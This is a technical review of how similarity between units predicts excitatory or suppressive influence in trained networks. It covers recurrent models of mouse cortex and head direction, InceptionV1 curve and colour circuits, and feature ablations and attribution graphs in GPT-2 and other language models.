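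Inhibition did follow a spatial pattern. Units that respond to movement in one direction tended to receive excitatory input from units with receptive fields in the area the movement comes from, and inhibitory input from units with receptive fields in the area ahead. Comparing only the units' orientation preferences would not have revealed this pattern, because it depends on where their receptive fields lie relative to the direction of motion.

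The training objective strongly affected the connections between units. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues trained the same architecture for other purposes and used an average correlation to measure how closely each network's pattern of connections matched that of the mouse. The prediction network scored 0.68. Networks that removed noise from the current frame or filled in missing patches scored 0.49 and 0.48, and one that reproduced the current frame with as little activity as possible scored 0.25. In a separate set of networks, the score peaked at 0.62 when the target was 33 milliseconds ahead and was lower for earlier or later targets. A rule about similar units that holds in a network trained for one task may therefore fail in a network of the same design trained for another.

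Replacing growing numbers of weights with the median weight harmed prediction more when the connections joined units with similar orientations than when they joined units with perpendicular ones. This agrees with the result from the digit network. With only mild noise in the image, removing the connections between similar units made no detectable difference to how well the network's activity separated stripes at different angles. With heavy noise, removing them made the separation worse (p = 0.005), while removing connections between dissimilar units had no significant effect. Excitation between similar units therefore appears to help when the input is unreliable, which is also when completion in a Hopfield network is useful.

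### Networks that keep track of direction

Tracking which way an animal's head is pointing poses a different problem, because the network has to hold a value that its input doesn't supply. Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, trained a network of 100 recurrent units to do this. The network received the starting direction and then only the speed of turning, and it had to report the current direction throughout. The weights started random, and any unit could excite some targets and inhibit others.

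After training, most active units fell into two classes. *Compass units* respond to a particular head direction and hardly at all to the speed of turning. *Shifters* also respond to a particular head direction, but mainly while the head turns one way, either clockwise or counterclockwise.

Compass units have positive weights to compass units with similar preferred directions and negative weights to those with opposite ones. Among the trained networks here, this is the clearest case of similar units exciting each other and dissimilar units inhibiting each other. The arrangement suits the task because the head points in one direction at a time, so units for neighbouring directions should be active together and units for opposite directions should not. The active units form a "bump" on the ring of possible directions, and the connections keep it in place.

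A clockwise shifter, by contrast, excites compass units whose preferred direction is slightly clockwise of its own and inhibits those on the counterclockwise side, so its strongest effect is not on the most similar compass unit. Two compass units at the same angle from the shifter, one on each side, can have the same correlation or cosine similarity with it but receive opposite inputs. A regression of influence on similarity would average these effects and could find almost no relationship, even though the wiring is highly ordered.

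Cueva and colleagues tested the role of each class by cutting all its outgoing connections. When they cut the compass units' connections, the bump dissolved into scattered activity, and a bump formed again once they restored the connections. When they cut the clockwise shifters' connections while the head was still, the bump drifted counterclockwise. Evidently the two groups of shifters push the bump in opposite directions even when the head is still. Cutting the connections from both groups left the bump stable.

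These lesions show what each class does, but they don't measure the influence of one unit on another, and the weights are not a safe guide to it either. Holding one compass unit at a higher value would probably move the bump towards that unit's preferred direction. If the bump were at 90 degrees and the raised unit preferred 120, units that prefer 130 degrees would become more active and those that prefer 70 would become less active. If the bump were at 150 degrees, it would move the other way, and the effect on both groups might be quite different. One unit's influence on another could therefore be positive or negative, depending on where the head is pointing.

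### The single-neuron experiment before and after learning

*Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* (2021) measured influence in the same network before and after learning. The model has 512 excitatory and 64 inhibitory neurons. Each excitatory neuron receives an external input tuned to the orientation, fineness and rate of movement of a striped pattern. The simulation sets the connections between excitatory neurons according to the correlation between the neurons' external inputs, so these connections are like-to-like from the start, and they never change.

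What the network learns is its inhibition. At first, the connections from excitatory to inhibitory neurons and back are random. Two learning rules then adjust both sets to bring every excitatory neuron close to the same target for every stimulus. If $h_j$ is the net input of excitatory neuron $j$, the quantity to be minimised is

$$\mathcal{E} = \Big\langle \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (h_j - \rho_0)^2 \Big\rangle_{\text{stimuli}}$$

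where the target $\rho_0$ is one spike per second. An inhibitory neuron's connection onto an excitatory one grows when the first is active while the second is above its target. The connections in the other direction grow when an active excitatory neuron feeds an inhibitory one that is receiving more excitation than its own target. After 500 passes through the 1,728 stimuli, inhibitory neurons had developed preferences for particular patterns, and they had strong connections in both directions with excitatory neurons that shared those preferences.

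The simulation then repeated the mouse experiment for 90 of the 512 neurons. Each time, it gave one excitatory neuron extra input, let the network settle, and recorded how much every other excitatory neuron changed, across a range of stimuli.

Before learning, influence was more excitatory the more similar the two neurons were. After learning, the relation reversed, and the most similar neurons were suppressed the most. The excitatory connections were identical in both tests, so the reversal came entirely from inhibition.

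The simulation had to train both the connections into inhibitory neurons and the connections out of them. When it froze either set at its random starting values, similarly tuned neurons still excited each other at the end of training. With the inputs frozen, inhibitory neurons pool signals from excitatory neurons of every kind, so they have hardly any tuning to pass on. With the outputs frozen, they develop some tuning but inhibit arbitrary targets. The prediction network resembles this second case, since its inhibitory units receive tuned input but send out largely untuned inhibition.

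Individual neurons varied widely around the average. The more strongly a neuron drove the inhibitory cells overall, the more it suppressed the rest of the network (r = −0.6). Learning also made the neurons less alike while it built suppression between those that remained similar. The average share of one neuron's response pattern that another could account for dropped from 6% to 2%.

The network's training objective makes this result less surprising. The objective penalises any input above the target, so the network learns to cancel the extra excitation that a stimulus brings. When an experimenter drives one neuron, the inhibitory cells respond much as they would to that neuron's preferred stimulus, and they suppress the other neurons that the stimulus would have excited. Image classification doesn't require a network to keep every unit at the same level. The model therefore shows that learning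 can turn like-excites-like into like-suppresses-like, but not that training on an ordinary task will do so.

In mice, inhibition becomes selective later in development than excitation does. Researchers could therefore test the model by stimulating single neurons in young mice. If the model is right, this should raise the activity of similar neurons, and the suppression should appear only with age.

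### Silencing every unit in a navigation network

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, intervened on every unit of a network trained on a task. Their main example is an agent with 512 recurrent ReLU units. The agent moves along a virtual track and earns a reward if it stops inside a short zone in the middle. A signal marks the zone on half the trials, and on the rest the agent has to work out its position by adding up its speed over time.

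Hawes and Nolan cut each unit's effect on the recurrent network in turn, leaving its connection to the output layers intact. They fed the network the same sequence of inputs each time, at a constant speed, and measured how far the most likely stopping point moved along the track. They call this distance the unit's displacement score.

Units with similar activity along the track could have markedly different displacement scores. So could units that contributed equally to the main patterns in the population's activity, even though those patterns encode the agent's position and control where it stops. Hawes and Nolan could shift the stopping point predictably by changing fewer than 2% of the units when they chose them by displacement score. They needed larger groups when they chose units by their contribution to the main patterns. In this network, similar responses are a poor guide to similar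 effects on behaviour, as Lange and colleagues found for groups of units in small feedforward networks.

Hawes and Nolan did find structure in the connections, however. They broke the matrix of recurrent weights into 512 simple patterns and ranked them by strength. The first two were on average about five times as strong as the rest. In the leading patterns, units with similar displacement scores were strongly connected to one another, and sorting the units by how their activity varied with position showed a similar structure.

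A network rebuilt from only the five strongest patterns earned more than 75% of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but exceeding 99% required at least 224 patterns. The weaker patterns correct the small errors that build up when the speed changes. When Hawes and Nolan removed the weaker patterns' input to the top two and ran the agent at half its usual speed, it soon earned no rewards on trials without the signal. A description of the wiring that keeps only the strong links between similar units would therefore omit connections that accurate behaviour depends on.

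These experiments cover different parts of the influence matrix, in which each row holds one source's effects on all targets. The model with learned inhibition covers 90 of the 512 rows, restricted to excitatory neurons. The navigation study tests all 512 sources but only one target, the stopping point, so it covers one column. The digit, prediction and head-direction studies change connections and measure performance or the activity of whole classes. None of the five studies measures how every unit influences every other in a network trained on a task.

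Such a map would take little extra work, since each run that silences a unit in the navigation network also produces the activity of the other 511. Researchers could record that activity, compare it with the normal run, and relate each unit's change to its similarity to the silenced unit. They would have to choose how many time steps to wait before measuring, because the direct connection acts after one step and longer routes act later. Measuring at several delays would show whether the sign of the effect changes over time.

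### One unit or many

Even a complete map of single-unit influences might not predict what happens when several units change together. In the mouse cortex, Ogando and colleagues found that stimulating ten or more similar neurons had the opposite effect to stimulating one or two. This could not happen in a linear network, because the effect of ten inputs would be the sum of ten single effects, and the total would be negative if each of them were.

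A limit on inhibition is enough to produce the change. Suppose each stimulated neuron adds 0.2 to a similar target directly and takes away 0.3 through inhibitory cells, which can take away no more than 0.9 in all. With $n$ neurons stimulated, the target changes by

$$0.2\,n - \min(0.3\,n,\ 0.9)$$

One neuron lowers it by 0.1 and two lower it by 0.2, but ten raise it by 1.1. The effect changes sign between four and five neurons. This is only an illustration, and other nonlinearities could have the same effect in the cortex.

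Units in trained networks are also nonlinear, so a test on such a network would have to vary both how many similar units it changes and by how much. The connection ablations described above harm performance, but they remove many weights at once, so the influence between single units could still be either positive or negative.

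## Image networks: which units excite and inhibit each other

In a feedforward image classifier, the weights between neighbouring layers show what direct effects a unit could have on later units. The best-studied example is InceptionV1, a Google network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how some of its units connect, starting with a family that detects curves.

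### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies each unit at every position in the image. The connection between two units is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each position of the source relative to the target. The sum that enters the ReLU of unit $j$ at position $p$ is

$$s_j(p) = b_j + \sum_i \sum_d W_{ij}(d)\, h_i(p+d)$$

where $d$ runs over the positions in the grid.

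The layer mixed3b contains ten curve detectors, each with a different preferred orientation. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Much of their input comes from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, mixed3a, through grids of 5 by 5 weights. Olah and colleagues found that the sign of these weights depends on how the two orientations compare:

- If the early and late detectors prefer the same orientation, the grid contains a curve of strong positive weights, with small negative or zero weights around it. The late detector is checking for the right kind of curve at each point along its length.
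- If the orientations are similar but not identical, the weights are still positive, and often stronger along the part of the curve where the two match better.
- If the orientations are opposite, like an arch and a bowl, the weights along the curve are negative.

The ten detectors are close to being rotated copies of one another, and so are their weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write this symmetry as

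$$W_{a\to b} \approx W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

where $T$ rotates both units' preferred orientations by the same angle, along with the grid. The weights therefore depend on the difference between the two orientations and not on either one alone. For direct effects between curve detectors, like excites like.

The inhibition probably makes the late detectors more selective. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) drew artificial curves at many angles and found that the detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to the opposite orientation, while those in mixed3b do not. Suppose each early detector responds at 1 to its preferred curve and at 0.2 to the opposite one. A late detector with a weight of +1 from the matching early detector and −1 from the opposite one then receives $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for its preferred curve and $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$ for the opposite curve. The ReLU turns the negative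 value into zero.

Responses to real images fit the pattern in the weights. Cammarata and colleagues sorted images by the sums they produced in one late detector, unit 379 of mixed3b. The images with the highest sums contained curves at the unit's preferred orientation. Those with sums near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arcs, though some contained curves about 45 degrees from that orientation. The images with the lowest sums contained curves more than 45 degrees from it.

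The published diagrams probably make the circuit look tidier than it is. For the analysis of symmetry, Olah and colleagues picked four detectors at 90-degree intervals because their weights were clean. Many smaller connections remain unexplained. The grids also combine two steps of the network into one and ignore the ReLU between them, so they only approximate the real connection.

The ten neurons also leave gaps in the range of orientations. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two orientations, help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports dictionary features that respond to curves at the missing orientations. A map of influence between individual neurons would leave out these features.

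### Patterns other than like excites like

Units that detect colours follow a different rule. Some units in InceptionV1 respond to one hue in the centre and the opposing hue around it. Olah and colleagues found that each one is excited by the unit for the same hue in the layer before, inhibited by units for slightly different hues, and connected to units for very different hues with weights close to zero. In early layers, units for very different hues also inhibit. Later layers already receive signals that separate those hues, so inhibition there is concentrated among hues that are easy to confuse. Olah and colleagues chose these units, too, for their simple connections.

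This resembles the curve that Sadeh and Clopath found in their model of the cortex, with excitation at very high similarity and suppression at moderate similarity. A single regression coefficient can misrepresent such a curve. For example, suppose eight hues are evenly spaced around the colour wheel, and the weight is +1 for the same hue, −0.6 for each neighbouring hue and 0 for the rest. Regressing weight on similarity, measured as the cosine of the angle between two hues, gives a slope of 0.04, which looks like no relation. Leaving out the pairs with identical hues changes the slope to −0.36, which looks like clear competition.

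In some circuits, only one kind of similarity determines whether one unit excites or inhibits another. For example, units that detect a horizontal boundary between colours excite a detector for horizontal lines, and units that detect a vertical boundary inhibit it, whatever the colours are. Similarly, only some tuning properties predicted suppression in the mouse.

A unit's influence on another can also depend on position. Some units respond to a person beside an animal, and human detectors in the previous layer excite them on one side of the grid and inhibit them on the other. Summing this influence across the grid could make it look close to zero.

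Whether inhibition appears to be between similar units can depend on the images used to measure similarity. InceptionV1, for example, processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways over three layers. Units in each pathway inhibit later units in the other, and a further layer combines the two into a unit that responds to heads facing either way. Suppose a left-facing unit and a right-facing unit each respond at 1 to a head facing their own way, at 0.3 to one facing the other way and at 0 to everything else. If one image in ten shows a dog, with both directions equally common, the two units have a signal correlation of about 0.51. On images of dogs alone, the correlation is −1. The same inhibitory weights would therefore count as inhibition between similar units on a varied set of photographs, but between dissimilar units on a set of dogs.

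### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

Cammarata and colleagues built their own curve detectors to answer the objection that people who read an algorithm from a network's weights see the patterns they expect. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of them set the weights using only an understanding of how the circuit works, without looking at InceptionV1's weights. The hand-built network has around 50,000 parameters. It combines edge detectors into line and early curve detectors, then combines those into full curve detectors. At each stage, a unit receives positive weights along the line or curve it detects.

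Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this by showing artificial curves to both networks. They report in *Curve Circuits* that the hand-built detectors approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations. The symmetry makes it feasible to set so many weights by hand, because rotating the weights for one orientation gives the weights for the others.

This is good evidence that the described pattern of excitation and inhibition is enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 detects them in exactly this way, because different sets of weights can produce similar responses. Shah notes that the hand-built detectors are less robust to changes in colour and texture than the originals. Some of the small unexplained weights in InceptionV1 may provide that robustness.

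### A weight has no effect while its source is off

The source contributes $W_{ij}(d)\,h_i$ to the target's sum, so a weight affects the target only when the source is active. Curve detectors are usually inactive (those in mixed3b are active at only about 10% of positions), so their outgoing weights usually have no effect.

To see which connections matter on a particular image, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each weight by the activity of its source unit. This product, called the source's *attribution*, is its contribution to the target unit's sum on that image. Visualising the attributions for unit 379 revealed faint curves that the person labelling the images had missed.

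Unit 379 is usually off, because its summed input averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. An active source cannot suppress a target that is already off, so the negative weight from an opposed curve detector makes a difference only when something else in the image would have switched unit 379 on.

### Images that excite and inhibit at once

A ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so training has little reason to make a unit's sum very negative. Yet researchers usually study inhibition by finding the images that push this sum furthest below zero. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) instead looked for images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time.

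For a target with sum $f$, they added up the positive and negative attributions of the units in an earlier layer separately:

$$E^+ = \sum_i \max\Big(h_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i},\,0\Big), \qquad E^- = \sum_i \max\Big(-h_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i},\,0\Big)$$

This is useful only if $E^+ - E^-$ tracks $f$. In a test on the scores for 20 randomly chosen categories, using all the ImageNet validation images and several networks, the correlation between the two was close to 1 for most layers but dropped sharply for pixel attributions.

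A *maximally tense image* has a large $E^+$ and a large $E^-$. Made-up numbers for a curve detector show why such images are informative:

| Image | $E^+$ | $E^-$ | Output | Output without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Opposed curve | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain patch of colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both curves | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

Removing the inhibition changes the output only in the last row.

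Hamblin and colleagues found all four kinds of image for unit 379. Some of its tense images were easy to interpret, with a matching curve in one place and an opposed curve in another. In others, different units excited and inhibited unit 379 at the same position, so a heat map of the image could not show what each unit was responding to.

Features in deeper layers also lack clear opposites. In the first layer of InceptionV1, the images that most inhibit a feature look roughly like those that most excite it, with the colours reversed. Hamblin and colleagues showed people the most exciting images for 15 features in each of three layers and asked them to pick the most inhibiting image. People could learn to do this for the first layer but not for the two later ones. Inhibition from the opposite feature, as in the curve circuit, may therefore occur mainly in early layers, where features such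 as orientation and colour have opposites.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, propose a more general account. About half the weights in a typical deep network are negative, and they argue that these weights give each feature an *inhibitory surround*, which keeps its responses selective. A banana detector, for example, should not respond to a yellow duck bill, so it needs inhibition from units that detect duck features. Here, as with neighbouring hues, the inhibition is between features that are easy to confuse. Hamblin and colleagues report that the results of disabling inhibitory connections supported the account, but their conference abstract gives no effect sizes.

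Work on whole categories gives similar but less direct evidence. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes removing connections from a network to find the circuit that recognises each category. On a measure of how well the circuit did the output unit's job, the median circuit needed only 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. The score peaked at a median of 188% of the full network's, with a median of 13.3% of connections left. The researchers suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, which the reduced circuit no longer contains. The procedure may instead have removed more inhibition than excitation, which would also make the output unit respond more strongly to its own category.

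### Inhibition between unrelated features

Superposition can produce the same combination of excitation and inhibition without competition between similar features. Hamblin and colleagues showed this with small networks that had to output the absolute values of six independent inputs. Each input needs two hidden units, one for positive and one for negative values, so 12 hidden units are enough to keep the inputs separate. Each input affected only its own output in the network with 12 hidden units, but in those with 10, 8 or 6 it also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the inhibition kept those outputs off.

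To see how common this is in InceptionV1, they took 20 random units from each layer and selected a set of images for each unit. If the sets contain $m$ images each and $X_i$ is the set for unit $i$, their measure of uniqueness is

$$U = \frac{|X_1 \cup X_2 \cup \dots \cup X_{20}|}{20\,m}$$

$U$ equals 1 if no two units share an image and 0.05 if all units have the same set of images. It was close to 1 in every layer when the sets contained the images that activated each unit most, but it fell substantially in the deeper layers when they contained the images with the largest total attributions, positive and negative together.

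Many deep units thus receive strong excitation and inhibition from the same images, even though different images activate them. Superposition would produce this pattern if those images contained features that interfere with many others. This explanation implies that some of the inhibition in deep layers comes from features unrelated to the target, which would weaken any link between feature similarity and inhibition there.

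### Class-selective units and the output

The target of an intervention can also be the network's answer. If a unit responds mainly to one category, such as a breed of dog, does the network need it to recognise that category? Researchers have usually measured this preference with a *class selectivity index*. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, define it as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

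where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the category that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A unit that responds equally to every category has an index of 0, and one that responds to a single category has an index of 1. If the two averages are 6 and 2, the index is 0.5.

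The early ablation studies seemed to give conflicting results. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Morcos and colleagues (2018) used ablation and other methods and found that networks with more class-selective units did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. Zhou and colleagues (2018) then found that ablating a class-selective unit made the network worse at particular categories, though not always the one the unit preferred. Accuracy on other categories often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

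These findings are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over categories. Suppose a test has ten categories with 100 images each, and ablating a unit reduces the number of correct answers in one category from 80 to 60 but adds two in each of the other nine. Accuracy in the damaged category falls by 20 percentage points, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, or 2 images in 1,000. If there were 1,000 equally common categories and accuracy in one fell from 80% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by just 0.08 points, even if no other category improved.

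Other categories can improve because they compete at the output. A classifier turns its scores $z$ into probabilities $p$ with a function called softmax, which makes them add up to 1. Hamblin and colleagues mention it as a separate way for one category to inhibit another. For two different categories, the effect of a small change is

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} = -\,p_i\,p_j$$

If two dog breeds each have a probability of 0.45 and a teapot has 0.001, raising the first breed's score by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the second breed's probability by about $0.2\,\delta$ and the teapot's by about $0.0005\,\delta$. In absolute terms, categories suppress each other most when both seem likely for the same image. In relative terms, the second breed's probability and the teapot's fall by the same proportion, $0.45\,\delta$. Ablating a unit that supports one breed reverses the effect, so the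 network then correctly classifies some images it had wrongly assigned to that breed.

Leavitt and Morcos also review two studies that qualify the earlier results. Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed those results when they ablated one unit at a time, but ablating units cumulatively suggested that selectivity helps. Redundancy among the units could explain the difference. Ukita (2018) measured selectivity for orientation instead of category and found that ablating the most selective units did more damage than ablating the least selective ones.

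### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had learned to use. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the error the network minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They left out the output layer because its units have to be selective. For each setting they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

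Reducing selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. In ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, it raised test accuracy by over 2%. In ResNet20, trained on small images in ten categories, reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity, even slightly, significantly lowered accuracy.

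The index measures one unit at a time, so the penalised networks could have kept the same information in combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty had reduced their selectivity too.

These experiments show that a network can classify images well with hardly any class-selective units. They do not show whether such units matter in a network that has them, which Zhou and colleagues tested. Units with low class selectivity can also be important. The selectivity index measures how much a unit's average response differs between categories, so it is probably low for a curve detector, since curves occur in photographs of clocks, cups and wheels. Yet later units in InceptionV1 use the curve detector's output to detect circles and spirals.

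## Language models: similar features in successive layers

When researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer of a transformer, many features have a close match one layer later, because the layers share the residual stream. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most direct test in a language model of whether a feature more strongly affects next-layer features whose responses are more similar to its own.

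### Ablating features in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and the autoencoder for each one had 24,576 features, which makes about 6.6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers. Balcells and colleagues calculated four measures of similarity for these pairs over 10 million tokens of text. Two were signal correlation and Jaccard overlap. The other two depend on which feature comes first:

- *Sufficiency* is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is.
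- *Necessity* is how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is.

For every measure except the correlation, a feature counted as active if it reached at least 20% of its maximum.

They then divided the range of each measure into ten equal bins. For each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers, they drew ten feature pairs at random from each bin, giving up to 1,100 feature pairs per measure. For each feature pair, they set the earlier feature to zero, kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the stream, and recorded how much the later feature changed.

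Drawing equally from every bin was necessary because most pairs are rarely, if ever, active together. Between layers 4 and 5, for example, 86% of pairs were active together ten times or fewer in the 10 million tokens. A simple random sample of 1,100 pairs would have contained hardly any similar ones.

The average effect rose with similarity on all four measures, least clearly for Jaccard overlap, but the relation was loose. Balcells and colleagues describe the correlation between two features as only weakly related to the causal effect. Some of the scatter may arise because they recorded raw changes in activity, and features vary widely in how active they get.

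Jaccard overlap may do worst because it gives low scores to features that become more specialised. In one chain of related features, a feature in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a feature in layer 4 responds only to evidence in court. Suppose a later feature is active on a third of the tokens that activate an earlier one, and on no others. Ablating the earlier feature might switch the later one off every time, but their Jaccard overlap is only 0.33. The later feature's necessity is 1, and the correlation is 0.58 if each feature is either on or off and the earlier one is on for 1% of tokens.

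The experiment doesn't show whether similar features excite or suppress each other, because Balcells and colleagues took the absolute value of the average change. They also describe the effect as an average over inputs where both features are active. That would leave out the strongest suppression, in which the source always keeps the target off, so the two are never active together. Ablating one feature at a time also misses redundant sources, as in the earlier OR example.

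### One direction, read twice

A very high similarity often means two autoencoders have found the same direction. One feature related to panic recurs in each of the first six layers, and each version correlates at 0.96 or more with its match in the next layer. Balcells and colleagues call a feature *passed through* if it has a match with a correlation of 0.95 or more. They chose this threshold after a person compared descriptions of paired features and judged whether the descriptions meant the same thing. By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in the later layers.

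The influence of a passed-through feature on its match is real, but it involves little or no computation. Let $\mathbf{m}(\mathbf{x})$ be everything a layer adds to the stream $\mathbf{x}$. If the source has activity $a$ and write direction $\mathbf{v}$, and the target has read weights $\mathbf{u}$, ablating the source changes the target's sum by

$$-\,a\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}) \;+\; \big[\mathbf{m}(\mathbf{x}-a\mathbf{v})-\mathbf{m}(\mathbf{x})\big]\cdot\mathbf{u}$$

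The first term does not depend on what the layer does. If $a = 5$ and $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0.9$, this term contributes a drop of 4.5. If the layer's response adds another 0.5, the total drop is 5, and nine tenths of it comes from the residual stream carrying a direction forward. Measuring this drop is more like recording one neuron's spike at two points along its axon than like recording a second neuron's response.

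Holding $\mathbf{m}$ at its normal value would separate the two terms, but Balcells and colleagues measured only the sum. Passed-through features probably explain much of the effect in the top bin and less of the rise across the lower bins, though partly overlapping directions would produce a smaller effect of the same kind there.

Other pairs look more like computation. A layer 2 feature for Estonia is almost never active unless two layer 1 features are both active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for a mix of names that includes Estonian ones. A general feature for "Life" in layer 1 is predictable from either of two layer 0 features, one for organisations with "Life" in their name and one for terms such as "Half-Life". These resemble the AND and OR arrangements described earlier, but the evidence is co-activation, not ablation.

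### Matching features by direction

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, matched features by the cosine similarity of their write directions, a measure that shows the sign of the effect and requires no data. Balcells and colleagues had dropped this measure after unpromising early results, but Laptev and colleagues found that it was a good predictor of which features were active together in Gemma-2-2B.

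For each target feature in the residual stream after a layer, they looked for the closest match in three places: the stream before the layer, the output of the attention heads and the output of the feedforward layer. They then removed the matches that were active and measured the change in the target as

$$1 - \frac{z_{\text{new}}}{z_{\text{old}}}$$

where $z$ is the target's activity. A target that falls from 8 to 2 scores 0.75, and one that rises from 8 to 10 scores −0.25.

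They applied this to 13,106 active features in layers 6, 12 and 18. On average, removing a matched feature lowered the target's activation, so the matched features excited their targets. The method was very unlikely to find suppression, because it selects the candidate with the largest positive cosine, and a feature that directly suppresses the target has to write against the direction the target reads. The three places are also just upstream of the target on the same stream, so many of these pairs may again be the same direction read at two points.

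Removing the closest match switched the target off far more often than removing a feature picked at random from the five closest. So even among near neighbours, features with closer directions had larger effects. The experiment didn't compare these removals with removing an unrelated but equally active feature, so it doesn't show how much of the effect depends on similarity.

Many targets had more than one active match, such as one in the stream before the layer and one in the feedforward output. Removing one of several matches affected the target less than removing a target's only match. Laptev and colleagues usually had to remove all the matches to switch the target off. Removing only the match in the earlier stream was about as likely to switch off the other match as to switch off the target, so some matches evidently depend on one another.

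Matching features by similarity also missed many causes. Before any intervention, the largest group of features had no active match in any of the three places. When Laptev and colleagues removed all the matches they had found for a target feature, the target often stayed active. Its remaining input must have come from features with different directions, or from other tokens through attention.

They also used chains of matched features to steer the model's text. Starting from ten features for physics concepts, they followed the matches through all the layers and suppressed the resulting set while the model continued a sentence about theoretical physics. A second language model graded how much physics the text contained and how coherent it was. Suppressing features in many layers removed the topic with less damage to the text than suppressing only the original ten. When they amplified topics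 such as religion or marriage instead, intervening in several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent. Matched features thus have related effects on the output, but this is weaker evidence of causal influence between features than a measured effect of one feature on another would be.

### Influence on a single prompt

Ablating features one by one is slow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates influence from weights and activities. It replaces a language model's feedforward layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later layers.

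For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and the normalisation at their normal values and add the transcoder's errors back in. The sum that enters each feature is then linear in the activities of earlier features, so it splits exactly into contributions:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the summed effect of all linear paths from the source to the target, both directly through the residual stream and through attention heads. A source with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the target's sum. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows between the features, tokens and outputs active on the prompt.

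The graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the effects on downstream features. The influence calculated over all paths in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graphs are therefore a reasonable way to find strong influences, but both quantities were unsigned, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graphs get excitation and suppression right. The interventions also kept attention fixed. In a broader test, the replacement and the original responded similarly one layer after a change (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers.

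The graphs contain a clear case of similar features exciting one another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. A transcoder feature represents something its layer adds to the residual stream, so each Copenhagen feature not only reads the information written by the earlier ones but also writes more of it. Ameisen and colleagues call this amplification.

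With the cross-layer transcoder, the chain of similar features disappears. One early feature can write to all the later layers, so a single Copenhagen feature in layer 1 can replace several. Whether an experimenter finds influence between similar features can therefore depend on how the dictionary divides up the computation. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less faithful. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph does not show.

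### Groups of features that are active together

Similar features often occur in groups. Balcells and colleagues used a community-detection algorithm, which looks for densely connected clusters in a network, to group features whose activities were related across layers. Some of these *co-activation modules* were simple chains with one feature per layer. Others had several features in the same layer. In the examples shown, those features had cosine similarities of at least 0.75. Balcells and colleagues did not ablate whole modules.

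Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand into *supernodes* and intervened on these groups. In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three have positive connections to the same later features. Inhibiting either the "Digital" group or the "Analytics" group lowered the activity of a later group that promotes words beginning with "DA".

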